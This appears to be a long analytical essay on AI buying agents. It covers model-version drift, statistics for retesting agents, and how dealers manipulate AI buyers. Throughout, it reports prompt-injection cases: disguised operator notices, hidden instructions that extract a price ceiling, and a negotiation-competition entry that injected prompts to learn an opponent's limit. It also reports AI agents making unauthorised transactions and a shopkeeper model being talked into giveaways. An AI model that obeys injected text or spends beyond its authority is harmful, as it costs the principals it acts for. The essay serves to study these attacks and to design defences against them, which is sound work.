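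The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Anthropic had tested the instruction to be brief for weeks, but saw the harm only when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Users got lower-quality results, but Anthropic doesn't report that Claude exceeded its permissions. Still, an AI buyer that forgot why it had rejected a dealer might well order from him.

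A model's behaviour can also improve while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, and roughly the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results were similar in both months, which suggests that the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest had changed, rather than the test. The study used only 14 conversation starters and another AI graded the answers, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance.

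### A stronger model on the other side of the deal

A new model can stay within every limit and still be worse at buying. The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a December 2025 experiment in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's staff in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their AI should negotiate. Each person got $100 to spend. The AIs then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system, and nobody could step in.

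Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One all-Opus market was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed until they had filled in a survey.

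| | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more with Opus |
| Price for the same item, Opus selling instead of Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Price for the same item, Opus buying instead of Haiku | $2.45 lower |
| Average price of all items sold | $20.05 |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is even-handed | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling the AI to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so people represented by Haiku probably couldn't have closed the gap with better instructions.

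Most participants didn't seem to notice that they had done worse with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The participants were all volunteers from one company, and Anthropic points out that deals didn't happen at random, so Opus may have looked better partly because it found better opportunities.

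Anthropic compared two models here and didn't test an update. The result is relevant to updates only because a provider could replace a stronger model with a weaker one, for example to save money. Paying $2.45 more for a $20 item is paying about 12 per cent more. At that rate, a firm that spends $50,000 a year on office furniture would lose around $6,000, though the loss might be smaller because furniture often has a list price, which leaves less room for haggling. A $5,000 cap wouldn't reveal the loss. A finance department that compares hundreds of orders with past prices would have a better chance of noticing it than someone who had sold one bike.

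### Fixing the version

The simplest remedy is to keep using the same model. Developers let other companies' software use their models through an API. They offer snapshots there, which are dated versions that they don't update. A firm can request the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 instead of gpt-5-chat-latest, which could change. The Claude Code episode suggests keeping the rest of the system the same too. The three changes in that episode didn't affect the API, so a firm that used Claude through it, with its own instructions and settings, avoided them all.

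People who use a finished product have less control. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. OpenAI (2026) had earlier given ChatGPT users of Codex a month's notice that it would remove GPT-5.4 on 31 August, and told them to update any custom agents and scheduled tasks that relied on it. OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) for October say that some subscribers may see GPT-6.1 Terra in place of GPT-6.1 Sol.

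Snapshots last longer, but not indefinitely. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later.

OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often made unauthorised transactions in workplace tests when it had no confirmation policy. A firm can't tell from those tests alone whether Sol is worse than GPT-5, so it would need to test both before December.

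Staying on one model version also preserves its faults. Astra did much better than Sol in the same tests, so a firm that had locked in Sol and never reviewed the choice would have kept the less reliable buyer.

### Tying the mandate to a configuration

Since the model version will change eventually, the mandate could specify which version it covers. Along with the $5,000 limit and the expiry date, it would include a fingerprint of the snapshot's name, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the reasoning setting. Before each payment, a gateway would compare this fingerprint with the AI buyer's current configuration and block the payment if they differed. AP2 seems to allow this because it leaves room for new conditions.

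The firm can fingerprint its own instructions and tools, but when a provider hosts the model, the firm has only the provider's word for which model is running. Asking the model wouldn't help, because its description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A signed statement from the provider wouldn't prove which model is running either, but if it turned out to be false, the firm would have a clearer claim against a company that could pay damages.

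### What a clean retest rules out

When the configuration changes, the firm can run the old and new versions on the same trial purchases. But a test of the bare model may not carry over to the product the firm uses. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT.

Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether they had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. Its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. A firm that tests its AI buyer with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that appears when somebody turns reasoning off to save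 money. Turning reasoning down may be less risky, since a few hundred tokens (roughly, words) of it hid most of the effect. Kaplan also found that the change would not have shown in a single overall score, so a retest should count overspending, unauthorised promises and leaks separately.

Suppose the new version completes 300 trial purchases without a violation. If its true rate of violations were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none would be

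0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. The firm can thus be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but a rate close to 1 per cent remains possible, and that would mean about 100 violations in 10,000 actions.

| Independent trials, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Violations in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
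| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The trials have to be independent. Kaplan words each test question six ways but treats the six versions as one question in the statistics, because the answers tend to agree. If the firm's 300 trials were 50 situations worded six ways each, the first row of the table could apply in the worst case.

Showing that the new version is no worse than the old one takes far more trials. If the old version overspends in 0.1 per cent of orders and the new one in 0.2 per cent, the firm would need roughly 23,500 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Software can run that many simulated purchases, but someone has to write enough different test cases. Testing tools can also be withdrawn. OpenAI plans to close its platform for running such tests on 30 November 2026 and directs users to another product.

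### Suspending authority until the test is passed

A retest protects the firm only if the new version can't spend money before it passes. The firm could let the new version keep searching and comparing but have the payment company refuse its orders until then. Telling the AI buyer to wait isn't enough, because that instruction might not survive the change either. If the developer gives six months' notice, the firm can finish the test before the switch and lose no time. If the developer withdraws the old version urgently, the firm may have no approved version, and a person will have to place the orders until one passes.

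Deciding what should trigger a suspension is harder. If every software update did, the AI buyer might seldom be allowed to buy, but a rule that covered only new models would have missed all three changes to Claude Code, one of which was a routine attempt to make idle sessions resume faster. Most firms would probably do best to suspend authority when the model, its instructions, its payment tools or its reasoning setting changes, and to run some trial purchases every morning in case something else has changed. If the buyer broke its rules in 10 per cent of purchases, twenty trials a day would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one violation on the first day. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, that chance would be only 18 per cent, rising to about 94 per cent after two weeks.

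After the test, the firm can restore authority in stages, as it might for a new employee on probation. Suppose the new version has passed 300 trials but still overspends in 1 per cent of orders, each time wasting the full amount it may spend. Over the next 1,000 orders it would waste about $50,000 under a $5,000 limit and $5,000 under a $500 limit. If somebody checked 1,000 orders and found no violation, the firm would have good reason to raise the limit. But a firm that places 100 orders a year would need ten years to place that many, and OpenAI is retiring its GPT-5 snapshot after sixteen months. A small firm would have to rely on records pooled from many customers. The provider is best placed to collect those records, but it has a commercial reason to present them favourably.

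## Whether counterparties can talk an AI delegate out of its principal's interests

A retest shows how an AI buyer behaves with the dealers in the test. A real dealer wants the firm to pay more, and he can tell the AI buyer almost anything to make that happen. Dealers have always wanted to sway human buyers too, and the law is strictest about the crudest method, bribery.

### How the law treats a bribed agent

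In December 2004 a group of investors paid €211.5 million for the company that held a long lease on the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. Cedar Capital Partners, a hotel consultancy, negotiated for them. Cedar also had an agreement with the seller, who paid it €10 million after the sale. The investors sued, and the dispute ended in the UK Supreme Court with *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014).

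By then nobody disputed that Cedar had to pay the investors the €10 million, because it had never obtained their fully informed consent. The remaining question was whether Cedar merely owed them that sum or had held it on trust for them from the start. According to the WLR Daily headnote (2014), the court held that an agent holds a bribe or secret commission on trust for the principal. If the agent goes bankrupt, the principal is paid before ordinary creditors, and can also claim whatever the agent bought with the money. In an earlier case, a corrupt Hong Kong official had used his bribes to buy property in New Zealand.

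The principal doesn't have to prove that the bribe cost her anything, but it usually has. The UK Supreme Court reasoned that a seller who accepts €211.5 million and gives €10 million of it away might well have accepted €201.5 million. The briber can also be liable. In an 1879 case that the court discussed, a seller promised a company's director £3,000 out of a £20,000 price but never paid him, and had to pay the £3,000 to the company instead.

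English law also generally lets the principal rescind the contract, which means cancelling it and having each side return what it received, if that is still possible. The Bribery Act 2010 makes giving or taking a bribe a crime in private business as well as in government, with a prison sentence of up to ten years for individuals.

The doctrine of undue influence, which deals with pressure instead of payment, lets someone set aside a transaction she entered because another person abused his influence over her. A typical case is an elderly man who signs his house over to the carer he depends on. If he trusted the carer and the gift is hard to explain in any ordinary way, the carer has to show that the man made it freely. Courts presume influence between a solicitor and a client, or a doctor and a patient, without further proof. The doctrine protects people who rely on whoever is influencing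 them. An office manager haggling over chairs doesn't rely on the dealer, and the law expects her to look after her firm's interests.

### Words instead of money

Suppose a dealer would sell some furniture for $7,000, and the office manager is authorized to spend up to $10,000. The dealer offers her $1,000 to agree to $9,900. Bribery law suits this situation well because the payment leaves a trace in a bank account and a court can take the money from her. She also knows what would happen if she were caught, so she may refuse or report him, and he has to consider that before he makes the offer.

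A counterparty can talk an AI delegate into acting against its principal's interests without paying it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit, but staff used the office messaging system to talk it into offering numerous discount codes and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claude announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

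Nobody had paid Claude, so there was no bribe to trace or recover. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. The experiment shows that counterparties can talk an AI delegate into acting against its principal's interests, but not how often ordinary counterparties would succeed, because these customers were enjoying themselves and knew they were testing an AI.

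An ordinary dealer can keep trying, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a dealer has a 2 per cent chance of talking a firm's AI buyer into acting against the firm's interests each time he tries, he has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. A human buyer would stop taking his calls long before the hundredth. An AI buyer that starts each conversation afresh may have no record of the earlier attempts, and the dealer's own AI can make all hundred in an afternoon. The firm can reduce this risk by recording each dealer's attempts and limiting how many he gets.

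### Injected instructions, persuasion and exploited habits

A dealer can influence an AI buyer in three ways that call for different defences. With prompt injection, he disguises his text as an instruction, for example as a notice from the system's operator. With ordinary persuasion, he gives the AI reasons, true or false, such as an award, a rave review or a sad story about his business. He can also arrange his offer to exploit the model's biases, without giving any instruction or argument.

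Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested all three in a simulated market they built largely at Microsoft. AI assistants acted for customers who wanted a particular meal or a contractor's service, and other AI systems acted for the businesses. The assistants could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

To test manipulation, the researchers changed how some businesses described themselves. An honest description served as the control. Others contained fake credentials, invented reviews or warnings about rivals, and two contained prompt injections, one of them presented as an emergency. The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments the manipulative business received.

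Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulative business usually received less than one payment on average, though the stronger injection raised the average to 1.6 for Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and injections often redirected all their payments. Fake credentials and invented reviews also worked on the two open models.

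Those models are at least a year old, and newer ones may resist the same texts better. But the manipulative businesses in the study didn't learn from their failures, whereas a real dealer would rewrite his description until it worked.

The market also produced a bias that no business had set out to exploit. Every model favoured the first offer it received, and assistants accepted that offer in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Some models hardly ever chose the third offer, and even the model that compared offers best chose it only 13.3 per cent of the time. Without lying to anyone, a furniture dealer could profit from this bias by buying a faster server, so that his offers arrive first, instead of cutting his prices.

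### Offers built for a model's habits

Online shops know that human customers notice some places on a page more than others. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI shoppers do the same. They built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly rearranged the products to separate the effect of position from that of quality.

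All three models tested preferred the top row but differed in which column they favoured. Under the study's statistical model, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left one about 37 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent if position made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it only about 11 per cent of the time and favour the product to its right. A shop that could tell which model a customer was using could therefore put its most profitable product in the position that model chose most often.

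Telling the models to ignore position didn't significantly reduce the bias. It also persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page, so visual processing alone doesn't explain it.

Sellers can adjust their wording too. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI the sales figures of competing products and asked it to rewrite one product's description. A single rewrite significantly increased that product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which AI was shopping. The gain is modest, but a rewrite costs the seller almost nothing, and the new description may be true.

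### Getting the other side to reveal its limit

When the price is negotiable, the most useful thing the dealer can learn is how much the AI buyer can pay. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The organisers ran about 120,000 negotiations between these negotiators, including some over the price of a chair. All the negotiators used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions.

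The competition entry that won the most value for itself used prompt injection to make the other AI disclose what it was prepared to offer, then pressured it whenever it proposed anything worse. The other AIs rated the experience so poorly that the entry ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on that measure. The competition counted those ratings, so the tactic kept the entry from winning overall. Outside the competition, a dealer who used this tactic would be penalised only if the buyer remembered it and could shop elsewhere.

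The best overall entry made its AI prepare thoroughly before each negotiation and guarded its plans against such attacks. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. An AI can therefore guard its strategy without losing many deals. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that warm negotiators closed more deals but got less out of each one, so a firm whose AI buyer has learned to be pleasant to everybody may get worse terms.

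### When the target is a person

The most thorough evidence on AI persuasion concerns human targets. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with several kinds of skilled human persuader. In text conversations about British policy, AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, who included four world champions. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

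These findings are about people, so they don't show whether a dealer can talk an AI buyer round. They still matter to a firm that keeps a director in charge of large purchases, because the dealer's AI may then be arguing with her. The people in the study were also poor at recognising false claims. Whether they felt a persuader had lied to them barely depended on how many of his claims were inaccurate.

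In the study, AI seemed to win mainly by supplying more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When its messages had to match human ones in length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. As a precaution, a director could insist on short offers in a fixed format and take her time over them. The effects on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but that would be too late for a director who had already signed the order.

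### The $9,900 purchase

In the earlier furniture example, the dealer would sell for $7,000. The firm's AI buyer has a ceiling of $10,000 and agrees to pay $9,900.

The firm has paid $2,900 more than it needed to, although no limit has failed. The total price is within the mandate, so the gateway and the payment company let the payment through. A shared budget of $10,000 covers it, and the logs accurately record a purchase that the firm had authorised. If a person has to approve the order, she sees a price below the maximum she set.

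*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) makes the general point that two negotiators can both respect their limits and come away with very different gains. If b is the most the buyer would pay, s the least the seller would accept and p the price they agree on, the buyer's share of what there was to gain is

(b − p) / (b − s)

Here that is $100 out of $3,000, or about 3 per cent. A spending limit only ensures that the share isn't negative.

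An AI buyer can overpay without much pressure from the seller. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with up to $56 to spend on a product listed at $70. It opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it went straight to $56, treating its budget as a target. After training on negotiation, the model opened at $10 for the same product and bought it for $30. These two conversations were chosen as an illustration, so they don't show how common the fault is, but they suggest that training can correct it.

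Sellers can also be trained to negotiate. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example of a trained seller dealing with three AI buyers whose budgets it couldn't see. The seller asked each buyer for the full list price of $34.99, then concentrated on the one that kept raising its offer. That buyer, which had the largest budget at $38.37, went from $10.45 to $18.00 to $32.50, where they settled. As in Project Deal, where people with the weaker model got worse prices, the outcome may depend mostly on which side has the better negotiator.

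If the dealer had bribed a human manager to pay $9,900, the firm could recover the bribe and might be able to cancel the contract. But the AI buyer received nothing and acted within its authority. The firm will probably never find out that the dealer would have taken $7,000, because he had no duty to reveal it.

### Separating instructions from data

The most direct defence against prompt injection is to stop the dealer's text from reaching any model that can act on it. In one common design, a planning model sees only the director's request and decides on the steps. A second model reads the dealer's pages but has no tools and can only fill in set fields, such as the price, the delivery date and the size of the chair. Ordinary software checks that each field has the right form before passing it on. A hidden instruction to pay another account fits none of these fields, so it is not passed on.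 Muruaga's gateway protects the firm later, by blocking forbidden actions after an injection has misled the model.

The same separation should apply to claims about who has approved what. In the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. The shopkeeper accepted this, then became confused and announced that a human colleague had won the job of chief executive, and the experimenters had to step in. A dealer could tell an AI buyer that a director had agreed to a higher price. The firm can defeat this by accepting approvals only through a login or signature that the dealer doesn't have.

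Persuasion gets past this defence because the dealer's reasons, such as a ten-year guarantee on his chairs, are data that the AI buyer is supposed to consider. Software that removed every such claim would leave the AI unable to compare chairs. The firm can have the software check some facts independently, such as an award or a safety certificate, but not whether the dealer is as reluctant to lower his price as he sounds.

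### Hiding the ceiling

Many negotiating systems give the model its maximum price and tell it not to reveal that price. The instructions in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, do this. *MAGPIE* (2025) tests how well models keep secrets in negotiations, both when their instructions identify the secrets and when the models must infer what is sensitive. It also warns that a hint can do as much damage as full disclosure.

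The firm would be safer not giving the negotiating model the $10,000 ceiling. It can keep the number in a separate program that outputs only whether the model may accept a given offer. No injection can then extract the number from the model, because the model doesn't have it.

The dealer can still discover the firm's secret ceiling by trial and error. Suppose he starts at $12,000 and comes down by $300 at a time, and the AI buyer accepts as soon as the program allows it. The program blocks every price down to $10,200, then permits $9,900, so the firm pays almost its full ceiling. The program therefore needs a second, lower figure, such as a target of $7,500, and a rule that the model must get other quotes before agreeing to pay more than that.

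A pattern of offers can also reveal the ceiling. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) uses the example of Alice, whose AI negotiates a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. Cryptography prevents the insurer from reading the budget. But her AI makes large concessions early and smaller ones as it nears $3,000, so an observant insurer can infer where they will stop.

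The paper's remedy is to add randomness to the offers, so that similar budgets produce similar behaviour. It borrows a standard from data protection called differential privacy. For any two neighbouring budgets b and b′, and any set of possible offer sequences,

P(offers given b) ≤ e^ε × P(offers given b′) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no sequence is more than about 11 per cent likelier under one budget than under the other, so the insurer learns very little from watching. But the protection wears off with repetition. If the insurer can start 20 separate negotiations over the same budget, the guarantee weakens to ε = 2, and a sequence could be about seven times as likely under one budget as under the other. The firm would need to limit how often the same dealer can start again.

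Sometimes the two sides want to know whether a deal is possible before they spend time on it. One arrangement in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) has a verifier confirm that there is a price at which both would gain, without telling either side the other's limit. In the furniture example, the dealer would learn that the firm can pay at least $7,000, but not that it can pay $10,000.

All these methods protect information, but they don't stop a dealer from persuading an AI buyer to pay too much. A model that doesn't know its ceiling can still agree to a price that is below it but higher than necessary.

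### Checks outside the negotiation

A supervisor that takes no part in the conversation may be harder for the counterparty to influence. In the second phase of the shop experiment, the AI chief executive had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. The improvement was smaller than these figures suggest, because the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive.

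The supervisor and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and tended to miss many of the same problems. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both readily supported it. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Fixed procedures worked better. Anthropic made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, and let it see what it had paid for each item. Its prices became higher and more realistic, though it was also using newer models and better tools by then, so the procedures weren't the only cause. Staff still found ways to exploit it, and so did reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who took over a copy of the shop to test it.

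A firm can apply the same idea to buying. Software could collect quotes from at least three dealers, hold them until a set time, and then show them to the AI buyer in random order. A dealer would no longer gain by answering first, and no shop could choose where its product appeared. The firm could further reduce the effect of position by showing the AI the same quotes several times in different orders and taking its most frequent choice.

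Quotes also help with the $9,900 purchase. If another dealer offers similar furniture for $7,200, a rule that requires an explanation for paying 10 per cent more than the cheapest comparable quote would stop the order. Someone other than the AI buyer should decide which quotes are comparable, because the dealer may have convinced the AI that his chairs are unique.

For one-off goods without a market price, the firm has to test the AI buyer itself. It can run the AI against simulated dealers whose lowest prices it knows and measure how much of the gap between the dealer's lowest price and the AI's price ceiling the AI keeps. An average of 50 per cent might be acceptable, while an average of 3 per cent would show that the AI was paying almost the full ceiling. The test is only as good as the simulated dealers, so they should use the best tactics that real dealers are likely to have.

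### One trick, every copy

A sales pitch that works on one office manager may fail with the next, since people differ in temperament and experience. Copies of an AI buyer have the same parameters, so wording that works on one has a good chance of working on the others.

A dealer can justify spending more to find wording that sways an AI buyer when many firms use the same one. Suppose it costs him $2,000 to find wording that raises the price of an average order by $50. A single firm that places ten orders a year would bring him only an extra $500 a year, but 5,000 such firms using the same AI buyer would bring him $2.5 million. He can also rent the same model and practise on it in private, so his customers' logs contain no failed attempts that might have warned them.

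Every entrant in the negotiation competition used the same model, so one prompt injection could work against every opponent. After the first phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic warned that AI agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

The trick won't work on every copy of a model, because firms give their copies different instructions and tools. It also won't work forever. A developer that learns of it can correct every copy at once, and even an update made for other reasons can stop it from working. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. But a developer can't deliberately correct the problem until someone discovers it, and a customer who overpays by $50 within her limit has little reason to report it.

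Having a model from a different developer check the deal should help. In the simulated market, the kinds of text that redirected GPT-4o's payments had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This check wouldn't help with a weakness that all the models share, such as their preference for the first offer, so the firm has to change the procedure to address it.

### Remedies against the manipulator

Under English law, what the firm can claim from a dealer depends broadly on how he influenced its AI buyer.

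| What the dealer did | What the firm can do |
|---|---|
| Secretly paid the company that runs the AI buyer as the firm's agent | Recover the payment and usually cancel the contract; the payment may be a crime |
| Lied about the furniture | Claim damages or cancel the contract for misrepresentation |
| Hid instructions in his web page | Probably claim for deception, though the law is unsettled |
| Argued persuasively without lying | Nothing |
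| Replied first, or wrote an accurate description to suit the model | Nothing |

A dealer can commit fraud by lying to software, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to systems that respond without human involvement. Hidden instructions are harder to classify, because they may not assert anything about the goods. If they make the AI buyer disclose its firm's maximum price, using them might also amount to unauthorised access to the firm's data under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In *Quoine*, the Singapore case about automated trades, the trading firm's case was stronger because its programmer hadn't set out to exploit anyone's mistake. A dealer who wrote text specifically to mislead other people's AI buyers would struggle to make that argument.

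The doctrine of undue influence is unlikely to help the firm, because the AI buyer isn't a person whose free will the law protects and the firm didn't depend on the dealer.

The firm can add to its rights by contract. It could require dealers to promise that their pages and messages contain no instructions aimed at AI systems, and reserve the right to cancel any order that followed a breach. To prove a breach, it would need its own copy of everything its AI buyer read, since a dealer can later change the website or show AI visitors a different page than people see.

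Few firms would sue over $50, or even over $2,900. The marketplace where the dealer sells is in a better position to act, because it can compare his conversations across thousands of buyers and remove him if he is manipulating them. But it may not want to if it earns a commission on the higher prices.
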